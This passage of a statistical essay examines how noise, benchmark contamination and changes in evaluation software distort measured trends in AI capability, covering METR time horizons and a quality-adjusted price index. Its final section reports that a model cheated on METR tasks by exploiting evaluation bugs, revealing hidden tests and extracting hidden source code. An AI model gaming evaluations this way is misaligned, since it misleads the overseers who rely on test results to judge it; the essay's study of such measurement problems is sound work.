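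He models these errors as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the error follows a normal distribution. In natural logarithms, the standard deviation is 0.78 for a single timing and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging n timings divides the 0.78 by √n, so with four successful attempts it falls to 0.39, and 80% of the averages should be within a factor of about 1.6. Estimated lengths are therefore much less reliable than lengths averaged from several timings.

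These figures are somewhat uncertain. In a forum discussion of Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3 for some tasks, which would imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 instead of 1.05. In the same discussion, Korenblit, who refitted the data with an explicit model of timing error, reports that very large errors are more common than a lognormal distribution predicts, although Barry had found the lognormal fit reasonable.

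Random error in recorded lengths makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. An extreme recorded length is probably due partly to error, so the task's true length is likely to be closer to the average. Suppose true lengths and errors are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 1.5 doublings. The attenuation ratio is then 9/(9 + 2.25) = 0.8. Tasks recorded at 5 doublings above the average length are, on average, only 4 doublings above it. A model that solves half of them gets a horizon twice as long as it should.

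Below the average length, the bias reverses and horizons come out too short. If the noise were the same at every length, the whole trend would be too steep by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25.

METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, so noise should distort the overall trend less than it would over a narrower range. Using a simplified example, Zhao (2026) calculates in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that noise as large as that in a single timing stretches distances on the log-time axis by about 6%, and noise as large as that in a researcher's estimate stretches them by 11%. METR likewise found that adding independent noise to the human times hardly affected its main results. However, the distortion should be greatest for the most capable models, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, while the shortest have reliable ones.

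### Simulation-extrapolation

Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded task lengths, but an analyst can add more and see what happens. Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, uses this to estimate the result without noise:

1. Estimate the size and form of the noise already in the data.
2. Create many copies of the data with extra noise, whose variance is ζ (zeta) times that of the existing noise.
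3. Refit the model to each copy and average the results for each value of ζ.
4. Fit a curve through these averages and extend it to ζ = −1, where the total noise would be zero.

We can check this method on a regression whose true slope is known. Suppose noise has lowered a true slope of 1 to 0.80, as in the earlier example of a link between benchmarks. Doubling the noise variance (ζ = 1) lowers it to 0.67. Extending a straight line through these two results to zero noise (ζ = −1) gives 0.93, while an exponential curve gives 0.96. Both remove most of the bias, but the estimate depends on a curve extended beyond the data.

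For METR's data, Barry multiplied the task lengths by random lognormal factors, using the standard deviations above. He left the shortest tasks unchanged because METR had timed them differently and they had almost no effect on the results. He made 200 copies at each noise level, refitted the success curves, and extrapolated with an exponential curve:

horizon(ζ) = horizon(0) × e^(cζ)

The corrected horizon is horizon(0) × e^(−c). For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction lowered the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, a 36% drop. The fitted curve therefore implies that doubling the noise variance would lengthen the horizon by 57% on average.

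However, the individual simulations varied widely. With the noise variance doubled, 95% of them gave results between no change and a 150% increase. If the same range applied to the correction, the noise-free horizon could be anywhere from 4 hours 48 minutes to the original 11 hours 59 minutes. Barry warns against relying heavily on the corrected figures, because the size and form of the noise are uncertain.

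He also tried a simpler approach, shortening every task longer than eight hours to eight hours. This lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%. Shortening tasks would reduce horizons even if the original lengths were correct, so the reduction does not measure the bias. Some horizons remained above eight hours, which suggests that they did not depend on a few greatly overestimated tasks.

### What the correction does to the recent trend

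The SIMEX correction lowered the 50% horizons of the latest models but had little effect on those of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so recent growth looks slower.

Correcting for random noise in task lengths lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 0.65 doublings. If the uncorrected horizon had doubled every four months, it would have doubled three times in the year before that model's release. Subtracting 0.65 leaves 2.35 doublings, or one every 5.1 months. Over three years, the same correction reduces nine doublings to 8.35, or one every 4.3 months. A line fitted to all the models would usually change less than these endpoint calculations suggest. Random noise could therefore explain part of the recent acceleration, but it can't explain much of the long-run growth.

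The correction depends on the errors being classical. Zhao points out that they might instead be Berkson errors, where the true value scatters around the recorded one. Suppose an expert labels a group of tasks as eight hours long, and their true lengths scatter evenly around eight hours on a logarithmic scale. The label is then correct on average, so a model that solves half of them gets the right horizon, and there is no bias to remove.

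Adding noise to such lengths still increases the horizons, so SIMEX corrects for an apparent bias. In Zhao's simplified example, it over-corrects by 5.5% when the noise is as large as that in a single timing, and by 9.9% when the noise is as large as that in an estimate. The increase Barry found when he added noise therefore does not by itself show that the original horizon was too long.

This objection matters most for the longest tasks, because few of them have human timings. Errors in timings are probably close to classical, but an expert's best guess could have classical or Berkson error. As a partial test, an analyst could take the tasks that have both an estimate and a timing, and regress the logarithm of the timing on the logarithm of the estimate. The slope would be 1 if the estimates had pure Berkson error and below 1 if they had classical error. The result might not apply to the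 longest tasks, though, because the tasks people managed to finish are probably shorter and easier to estimate.

Researchers may also misjudge the lengths of long tasks, all in the same direction. METR's January note credits Tom Cunningham with pointing out that such an error could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. If every long task were recorded at 1.5 times its true length, frontier horizons would be too long by about 0.58 doublings, nearly as much as the SIMEX correction, while earlier horizons would hardly change. Recorded lengths could also be too short, because METR ignores failed human attempts. Counting them as evidence that a task takes longer would increase the measured lengths, probably most for hard tasks.

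Fithian's item-response model is an alternative to SIMEX that estimates each task's difficulty from the AI results as well as from its human time. If many AI models solve a task labelled as ten hours long, the task's estimated difficulty falls, so one bad label distorts the results less. The resulting capability estimates, once rescaled, closely match METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. This is reassuring about the overall trend, but because horizons range from seconds to hours, the estimates for one or two frontier models could still be considerably wrong despite such a high R².

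Converting difficulty back into minutes still requires the human times. These times should have their own error term, to keep timing error separate from real differences in AI difficulty between tasks of the same length. Moss's analysis includes those differences but treats the human times as exact, and he warns that his intervals are too narrow as a result. METR's published intervals also leave out timing error.

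### Capability as a predictor of price

Zhu's quality-adjusted price index has noisy capability estimates on the other side of the regression:

log price = α + βθ + month effect + error

The gradient β is the increase in log price for each standard deviation of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while their average capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations. The regression subtracts the part of the price change that higher capability explains. If measurement error makes β too small, the regression subtracts too little, and the price at constant capability appears to fall more slowly than it really did.

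Zhu compares three ways of treating the error, with all ten anchor benchmarks in the scale:

| Treatment | Median gradient | Annual fall in log price | 95% interval | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.11 to 0.89 | 40% |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.43 to 1.07 | 53% |
| Uncorrected estimates | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.59 to 1.19 | 59% |

Plausible values are random draws from the range of capabilities consistent with a model's scores. Zhu drew 20 sets of values, each with one value per model, calculated the index from each set, and averaged the results. Variation between the results widens the interval, so the interval includes uncertainty about capability.

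This method biases the gradient because Zhu generated the draws from benchmark scores alone. Each draw adds random variation, unrelated to price, to an estimate that already contains error. The procedure is like the noise-adding step of SIMEX without the extrapolation. The gradient fell to a median of 0.61 of its uncorrected value across the index's time windows. A standard error of 0.135, the median in Zhu's data, would reduce the gradient by only a few per cent, so most of the reduction probably comes from a minority of poorly measured models. To avoid the bias, the model that generates the draws would have to include price.

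Regression calibration replaces each estimate θ̂ with the value that the true capability is expected to have, given that estimate:

θ̃ = μ + λ(θ̂ − μ), where λ = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average capability of a comparison group, τ² is the variance of true capability around that average, and s is the standard error of the model's estimate. Zhu estimates τ² by subtracting the average s² from the variance of the estimates around μ. In the main version, the comparison group is the models first priced in the same month, and τ² is 0.275.

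For a well-measured model with s = 0.135, λ = 0.275/(0.275 + 0.018) = 0.94, so an estimate 1 unit above the group average has a calibrated value 0.94 above it. For a poorly measured model with s = 1, λ = 0.275/1.275 = 0.22, so the same estimate becomes 0.22 above the average. Zhu's largest standard error, 3.337, gives a λ of about 0.02.

The result also depends on the average used for comparison. The annual fall in log price is 0.79 (τ² = 0.376) when the average follows a linear trend in capability, and 0.63 (τ² = 0.825) when a single average covers the whole period. A single average is hard to justify when capability is rising, because it pulls the estimates for poorly measured new models towards the level of older ones.

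The order of the three rates is unexpected. If the classical assumptions held, the uncorrected gradient would be too small and regression calibration should increase it, but in Zhu's data calibration reduced it from 1.00 to 0.82. One possible reason is that price rises less steeply with capability among well-measured models, which calibration gives more weight. Another is that the errors are related to price. Either would violate the correction's assumptions, so the middle rate, 0.75, is not clearly the best estimate.

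Zhu does not know which treatment is correct and reports all three, which is more informative than the interval from any one method. The regression calibration interval also omits some uncertainty, because Zhu calibrated the capabilities once and resampled only the prices.

### Which correction to use

The choice depends on the role of the noisy quantity and on what the analyst knows about its error:

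| Use | Effect of random error | Suitable treatment | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability regressed on release date | Wider interval | Weight by 1/(τ² + s²) and leave the estimates alone | Standard error of each model's capability |
| Capability as a predictor | Gradient too small | Regression calibration, or plausible values that take the outcome into account | Standard errors, plus the spread of true capability |
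| Human time as the measuring axis | Horizons distorted, especially near the longest tasks | SIMEX as a sensitivity check, or a model that treats true task lengths as unknown | Repeated timings, and timings for some of the estimated tasks |

Regression calibration is unsuitable when capability is the outcome, because it can bias a growth rate estimate that was unbiased. For example, if λ were 0.8 for every model and μ were the average over the whole period, replacing the capability estimates with calibrated values would reduce the estimated growth rate by 20%.

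SIMEX is useful for METR's horizons because METR can rerun its curve fit on noisier data without deriving a formula for the bias. Regression calibration is simpler for an ordinary regression such as Zhu's. Both methods can use an assumed error variance when there is no direct evidence of its size, but the analyst should then try several plausible values and report how the result changes.

Measuring the same thing more than once gives better evidence. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* notes that regression calibration in nutrition research usually relies on repeated measurements of some participants. If researchers suspect systematic error, they also need a second method of measurement as a reference.

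For AI models, repeating the same tasks is not enough to estimate measurement error, because it doesn't capture how much the results depend on which tasks were chosen. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent given the task's length. Treating every run as a separate task would therefore greatly understate the error.

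An analyst with task-level results can instead split a benchmark randomly into two halves and score each model on both. If the difference between the two scores on a 100-task benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.4 logits across models of similar capability, its variance is 0.16. Each half then has an error variance of 0.08, and the full benchmark has an error variance of about 0.04. This method measures the error from sampling tasks, but it can't detect contamination or an advantage from the way the model was run if both halves share it. Detecting those requires results from a different benchmark or protocol.

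## Checking whether a benchmark measures the same thing in newer models

Corrections for random error assume that scores depend on capability in the same way in every generation of models. This assumption fails if newer models have trained on a benchmark's questions or many similar ones, because they then score higher than older models of equal capability.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if models of equal capability have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that opposes testing AI with exams designed for people, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993. In the notation used here, it is

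F(Y | θ, g) = F(Y | θ)

F is the distribution of the score Y, θ is capability, and g is the group. For a trend, each group is a release cohort, a set of models released in the same period. Once an analyst knows a model's capability, its release date should give no further information about its score.

Psychologists often check a weaker condition, metric invariance, which requires only that scores respond equally strongly to capability in each group. That isn't enough to estimate a trend, because a benchmark could separate models equally well in 2024 and 2026 and still score every 2026 model half a logit too high.

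Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume measurement invariance even among language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data. MMLU, for example, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Improving a model's law score therefore raises its average nearly six times as much as an equal improvement in chemistry, though law is not obviously a better sign of general ability.

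### Contamination and training for the test

The most direct reason a benchmark stops measuring the same thing is contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data. *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) cites a 2021 finding that about 30% of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the training data. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained small models on nine of the ten tests in HELM-lite, a public collection, and kept the tenth unseen. Their T5 models scored high on the nine tests and much lower on the tenth.

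A model can also gain an advantage without having seen any test question. *Skill-Mix* (2023) describes "cramming for the leaderboard", in which a developer uses a strong model to turn a few benchmark examples into a large set of similar training questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" for all practices that draw on knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, and they don't consider this malpractice.

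*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, selects pretraining text by its similarity to benchmark examples. A classifier predicts which documents are in the most similar tenth, and the method keeps the top 10% of the text by default. Deleting leaked questions would not undo the effect of this selection. The selection may also teach the model something useful, so it is hard to say how much of the resulting gain counts as error.

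### How drift changes the slope

The damage to a trend is easy to calculate if the advantage grows steadily. Let c_k be the number of logits by which scores on benchmark k become too high with each time step. Adding this drift to the earlier equation for a score gives

y_ik = θ_i − d_k + c_k t_i + e_ik

Capability follows θ_i = μ + γt_i + u_i, so

y_ik = (μ − d_k) + (γ + c_k)t_i + u_i + e_ik

The fitted slope is therefore γ + c_k, not the true growth rate γ. Adding more models makes the estimate of this sum more precise but can't separate γ from c_k.

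In the six-model example, suppose scores on test B are too high by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 logits for models 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively.

| Model (t) | Test A | Test B, original | Test B, inflated | Inflated B on A's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | – |
| 4 | – | 2.1 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 | – | 2.9 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The slope on test B alone rises from 0.90 to 1.10, the full drift of 0.2. The slope of the linked series rises half as much, from 0.95 to 1.05, because its first four scores come from test A, which has not drifted, and because model 3's inflated score lowers the estimated difficulty of B from 1.9 to 1.8.

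An analyst would be unlikely to notice this, because the only sign is that the gap between the two tests shrinks by 0.2 logits, from 1.9 for model 2 to 1.7 for model 3. With 100 tasks per test, the standard error of that change is about 0.6. If all four B scores were instead 0.4 logits too high, the link would subtract the whole excess.

Scores on several benchmarks can reveal differences in drift. Subtracting one score from another removes the model's capability:

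y_i1 − y_i2 = (d_2 − d_1) + (c_1 − c_2)t_i + noise

If one benchmark drifts by 0.3 per step and another by 0.1, the difference between them grows by 0.2 per step. Drifts of 0.2 and 0 would produce the same growth, so the analyst can't tell which pair is correct. If a joint fit weights the benchmarks equally, it estimates γ plus their average drift. Adding benchmarks therefore helps only if their drifts partly cancel. For example, four independent drifts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 leave a typical error of 0.1 in the average, but if all four benchmarks share a drift of 0.2, the error is still 0.2.

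### Testing for differential functioning

A benchmark shows differential functioning if it is easier or harder for one group of models than for another group of equal capability. Zhu tests for it by adding a term for release cohort to the capability model. With δ for the cohort's effect, the procedure is:

1. Match the models on capability. Fit all the benchmarks together, so that the curve logit(score) = a(θ − d) predicts each model's score from its estimated capability.
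2. Add the cohort term, which gives logit(score) = a(θ − d − δg). Here g is 0 for older models and 1 for newer ones. If δ is −0.5, the benchmark is half a unit easier for newer models.
3. Control for the score ceiling by adding a θ² term to the model both with and without δ.
4. Compare the two fits. If including δ raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.92, the improvement is significant at the 5% level, and the analyst flags the benchmark.
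5. Remove the flagged anchors, refit the whole scale, and see how far the final result moves.

The θ² term is needed to control for the ceiling because the newer cohort contains more of the strongest models, whose scores flatten near the top of a benchmark and fall below the fitted curve. Without it, the cohort term would absorb this shortfall, and the benchmark would look harder for newer models even though the real cause is a lack of difficult tasks. That could also hide contamination, which makes a benchmark look easier for newer models.

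The test also needs models of similar capability from both periods. Since capability rises strongly with release date, the comparison relies mostly on the stronger older models and the weaker newer ones. The two groups may differ in size and training method as well as in their exposure to the benchmark.

A more serious difficulty is that the capability estimates used to match models come partly from the suspect benchmarks. Suppose ten benchmarks have equal weight and newer models' scores are 1 logit too high on one of them. The newer models' estimated capability then rises by 0.1 logits, so the inflated benchmark looks 0.9 logits too easy for them and the other nine look 0.1 too hard. If six benchmarks are inflated by 1 logit, estimated capability rises by 0.6. Those six then look 0.4 logits too easy and the other four look 0.6 too hard, so the test is more likely to flag the four that are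 not inflated.

Purification deals with the milder case by removing the most suspicious items, re-estimating capability from the rest, and testing everything again. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did three rounds of this on the individual questions of five benchmarks, with results for at least 1,823 models on each. They compared model families, such as Qwen and Llama, but the same method would work for release cohorts with enough question-level results.

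Zheng and Yang kept the half of the questions that differed least between model families and ranked the models again. The overall rankings changed little. But on four of the five benchmarks, among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places. To find out how much of this came from using fewer questions, they also drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size, with a similar mix of subjects and difficulty. On those, typically 11% to 25% of the pairs swapped. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, 34% swapped with the selected questions and 35% with random ones, so the swaps there are not evidence of differential functioning.

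Differential functioning can reflect a real difference in ability. If newer models have improved faster at reasoning than at recalling facts, a factual test will look harder for them than for older models with the same overall capability. Zheng and Yang tried to account for such differences by allowing for 8 to 128 dimensions of ability before looking for family effects. They acknowledge that their results may still include some real differences in ability. An AI index with a few dozen benchmark averages has far too little data for this adjustment.

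### Zhu's audit of the anchor benchmarks

Zhu tested the ten anchors that connect older and newer models on the capability scale, following a preregistered plan. The primary test compared models released before a benchmark was published with those released after. This design is better for finding contamination because the earlier models can't have trained on a benchmark that didn't yet exist. However, seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly all the models, so no comparison was possible.

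The secondary test groups models by calendar year of release, regardless of the benchmark's age. It could be run on nine anchors and flagged six of them.

| Anchor | Scores from models released before / after the benchmark | Primary test | Test by release year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 / 215 | No comparison | Flagged |
| WinoGrande | 0 / 137 | No comparison | Flagged |
| ARC | 0 / 133 | No comparison | Flagged |
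| HellaSwag | 0 / 107 | No comparison | Flagged |
| GSM8K | 1 / 161 | No comparison | Flagged |
| GPQA Diamond | 7 / 248 | No comparison | Flagged |
| MATH Level 5 | 0 / 108 | No comparison | Not flagged |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 48 / 182 | Flagged | Not flagged |
| WeirdML | 25 / 136 | Flagged | Not flagged |
| METR time horizons | 21 / 28 | Flagged | Too few models |

The six flags are unlikely to be due to chance. Nine tests at the 5% level would produce about half a false flag on average, and the largest p-value among the six is 0.0011. The p-values are probably somewhat too small, though, because some models appear more than once. For instance, MMLU's 215 scores come from at most 136 models.

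The cause of the flags is less clear. Zhu describes them as consistent with contamination but notes that models from different years also differ in other ways. For five of the six flagged anchors, most scores come from the models' developers, so a change in how developers ran or reported the tests could also have caused the flags. Epoch AI ran all 255 evaluations for the sixth, GPQA Diamond. Zhu's results table gives p-values but not the size or direction of each shift, so it can't show whether the flagged benchmarks were easier for newer models, as contamination would imply.

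The four anchors that remain after removing the six are not clearly sound either. Three of them failed the primary test, which couldn't be run on the fourth. For OTIS Mock AIME, the p-value was 0.25 without the ceiling control and below 0.0001 with it, so saturation may have been hiding a shift. MATH Level 5 is the only anchor that neither test flagged, and its p-value in the test by release year was 0.059. Zhu therefore warns that the audit can't show that the anchors that passed are clean.

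### What changed without the flagged anchors

Removing the six flagged anchors hardly changes Zhu's ranking of models (the correlation of 0.998 mentioned earlier), but it makes the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices much slower. The table shows the results under the three treatments of measurement error, listing the values for all ten anchors first.

| Treatment | Annual fall in log price | Difference (95% interval) | Capability gain | Price gradient |
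|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 → 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) | 1.46 → 1.57 | 0.56 → 0.42 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 → 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) | 1.45 → 1.53 | 0.82 → 0.43 |
| Uncorrected estimates | 0.89 → 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) | 1.48 → 1.55 | 1.00 → 0.48 |

The estimated price decline is 0.40 to 0.51 a year lower with regression calibration and with uncorrected estimates. Under plausible values, the difference is smaller and its interval includes zero.

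The capability gain in the table is how much the average capability of the models on sale rose between January 2025 and July 2026, in standard deviations. With uncorrected estimates, the gain rose slightly, but the price gradient, which is the extra log price per standard deviation of capability, fell by about half. This roughly halves the price rise that the index attributes to higher capability.

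The slope of log price on capability can change even if the models' ranking stays the same. Suppose three models have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 and log prices of 0, 0 and 1. The slope is 0.50. If new anchors move the middle model's capability from 1 to 1.8, the ranking and total range stay the same, but the slope falls to 0.30.

This result is not evidence that contamination doubled the measured growth in capability, and the steady capability gain doesn't rule out drift. Most of the spread among models comes from progress over time, so a drift that stretched the whole scale would increase both the gain and the standard deviation used as its unit. To measure the effect on a capability trend, an analyst should refit the trend with and without the flagged anchors and express both fits in a unit that doesn't depend on the spread of the models, such as the distance between two reference models.

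Zhu also points out that the list of exclusions comes from the audit itself, so the change in the index can't confirm that the flags were right. The change shows how much the index depends on six benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing any six of the ten anchors would weaken that link and might also change the spacing. A control like Zheng and Yang's would help. An analyst could refit the scale for each of the 210 ways to remove six of the ten anchors and check whether removing the flagged six has an unusually large effect.

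### Private tasks and newly written tasks

A more direct way to look for contamination is to compare a model's results on public tasks, which could have entered its training data, with its results on private ones. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks in its suite, or about 15%, and asked developers not to train on them. When it recalculated the horizons without these tasks, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, some up and some down.

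The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon fell by 40% (0.74 doublings), from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of the drop to RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of its attempts, up from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

METR thinks the results are probably legitimate, although they look like contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. The RE-Bench tasks are optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of this type. METR therefore sees the drop mainly as an example of how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

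The comparison would be more informative if the public and private tasks were similar. METR's suite has no private RE-Bench tasks, so removing the public ones also removes a whole type of work. An evaluator can avoid this by writing similar tasks and randomly choosing which to publish. Tasks that were never published may still end up in training data. *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* points out that OpenAI's models could have been trained on test cases that researchers submitted through the company's interface before it changed its default data policy in 2023.

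If a benchmark is already public, an evaluator can write new tasks to the same specification. A lower score on the new version does not by itself show contamination, because the new tasks may be harder. In a 2019 study cited by Sühr and colleagues, Recht and colleagues recreated the test sets of the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The models kept the same ranking as on the original sets, but their accuracies differed greatly. Later studies found cases where scores on the two versions were unrelated or even inversely related.

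A score gap between the old and new versions is informative if it grows with release date. Suppose older models score 0.3 logits lower on the new version than on the old one, and newer models score 0.8 lower. The 0.3 could be extra difficulty, but if the new tasks are the same kind as the old ones, the additional 0.5 suggests that the old version has become too easy for newer models. This comparison requires older models that are still available to run. It also can't detect training for the test's format, because that would help newer models equally on both versions.

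### Giving every model the same practice

An evaluator can remove the advantage some models get from familiarity with a test's format by training every model on that type of task before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed this approach, which they call train-before-test. They found that newer models at first appeared more accurate on MMLU than older ones with the same pretraining compute, but that old and new models followed the same relationship between compute and accuracy after the adjustment.

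The finding is that an apparent improvement in MMLU accuracy at a given level of compute came from preparation for the task. Newer models can still be more capable. The comparison holds compute constant, but developers have also increased the compute they use, so adjusted scores can still rise over time.

The correction depends on the data used for fine-tuning. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several data sets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the data set. Some benchmarks, such as AIME, have no official training set.

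Wang and Heckel therefore train models on the benchmark without showing them the answers. The model first learns the format by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. It then attempts each remaining question many times, and the training rewards answers that match its most common one. To check that this didn't just fit the model to particular questions, they trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same.

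They applied the method to the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' reported scores averaged 27 percentage points above the base model's. After equal practice, the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead. The reported scores came from different papers, so some of the 27-point gap may reflect differences in how researchers ran the tests.

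The adjusted scores estimate what a model can do after practice, so they suit comparisons of underlying ability between two generations. But a forecast of what people can do with models as released should also count the skills developers have already trained into them. The method requires permission to train the model, so outside evaluators can rarely apply it to the leading commercial systems.

### Drift that all benchmarks share

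Tests for differential functioning can detect a benchmark that drifts relative to the others, but not a drift that all the benchmarks share. In the six-model example, suppose that scores on both tests are inflated by an additional 0.2 logits with each successive model. Test A then gives 0.1, 1.1, 2.6 and 3.4 for models 0 to 3, and test B gives 0.7, 1.5, 2.9 and 3.9 for models 2 to 5. Both bridge models still score 1.9 logits lower on B than on A, so the tests appear to agree, but the linked slope is 1.15 instead of 0.95.

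A shared drift is plausible because most benchmarks consist of short, self-contained tasks with answers that a computer can check. Training on many tasks of this kind could raise scores on all of these benchmarks by more than it raises ability at other work.

Correlations with outside measures don't rule out a steady upward drift in capability estimates. Zhu found that estimated capability had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date and one of 0.70 in absolute value with LMArena's ranking of models by human preference. Drift would strengthen the correlation with release date and might hardly affect the one with LMArena, whose ranking also tends to place newer models higher.

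If one benchmark were known to be free of drift, the analyst could set its drift, c_1, to zero and calculate the drift of all the others from the differences between benchmarks. Private tasks in an unfamiliar format, given to old and new models at the same time, probably come closest to being drift-free. Without such a benchmark, the analyst has to assume a range for the shared drift and subtract it from the measured slope. If that slope is 1.15 logits per step and a shared drift of 0 to 0.3 is plausible, the growth rate could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.15, even before allowing for random error.

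## Accounting for changes in how models are run and scored

Scores can also rise because evaluators change how they run and score a benchmark. A change that helps every model equally leaves the slope of the trend as it was. The slope changes if newer models gain more than older ones from, for example, better agent software, or if only the newer models get it. Adding the protocol to the equation for a score in logits gives

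y_ip = θ_i − d + π_p + κ_ip + e_ip

Here π_p is the gain that protocol p gives to all models, and κ_ip (kappa) is the additional gain for model i. If evaluators ran old models under one protocol and new models under another, the difference in π creates a false step in the trend. Running every model under the same protocol removes the step but not the effect of κ. If κ grows with each generation, it adds to the fitted slope, as benchmark drift does.

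### METR's old and new software

When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two changes, METR ran three models on every combination of old and new tasks with old and new software. These are the 50% horizons for OpenAI's o3, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

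| | Old software | New software | Effect of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | × 0.83 |
| New tasks | 116 (72–192) | 119 (73–201) | × 1.03 |
| Effect of tasks | × 1.23 | × 1.53 | |

The new software lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones, so the same correction factor does not work for both. Applying the old tasks' factor of 0.83 to the new tasks would give a horizon of 96 minutes, but METR measured 119.

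For the same reason, the total change from 94 to 119 minutes can't be divided uniquely between tasks and software. If the tasks change first, they account for a 23% rise and the software for a 3% rise. If the software changes first, it accounts for a 17% fall and the tasks for a 53% rise. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of 1.37 for the tasks and 0.92 for the software, but an analyst who reports these averages should also show the four original values.

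The software may have affected scores even though the intervals for the two versions overlap widely, because those intervals mostly reflect the choice of tasks, which both versions share. METR therefore compared scores task by task. Of the five models it ran on the old tasks with both versions, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, and the other three showed no significant difference. The evidence that the software affects o3 differently on old and new tasks is weaker, because some of the gap between 0.83 and 1.03 could be due to chance in individual runs.

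The effect also differs between models:

| Model | Effect of new software, old tasks | Effect of new software, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | × 0.65 | × 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | × 1.05 | × 1.02 |
| o3 | × 0.83 | × 1.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | × 1.34 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | × 0.93 | – |

On the old tasks, the new software multiplies horizons by 0.94 on average, but applying that factor to every model would leave the doubling time unchanged. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, released 560 days apart, the horizon on these tasks doubled every 113 days with the old software and every 102 days with the new software. Most of that difference comes from GPT-4o, whose horizon is a third shorter with the new software.

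The bridge models for a change of protocol must therefore also come from several generations. If the tasks change at the same time, evaluators must run some old and some new models on both sets of tasks.

### How a scoring rule can affect only recent models

A rule for handling cheating affects only models that cheat. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within its constraints. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with ReAct, its simplest agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

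The model's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart. At METR's doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, that is more than 13 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

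In an invented example, a model makes 40 attempts at long tasks: it solves 10 honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 10. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure and 50% if it counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 10 out of 30, or 33%, which is correct only if the model would have solved the other ten tasks at the same rate. That is doubtful, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have solved none of those ten tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes it would have solved all of them. Its rate without cheating therefore lies between 25% and 50%, provided the evaluator has caught all the cheating. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules, so it makes all three rates too high.

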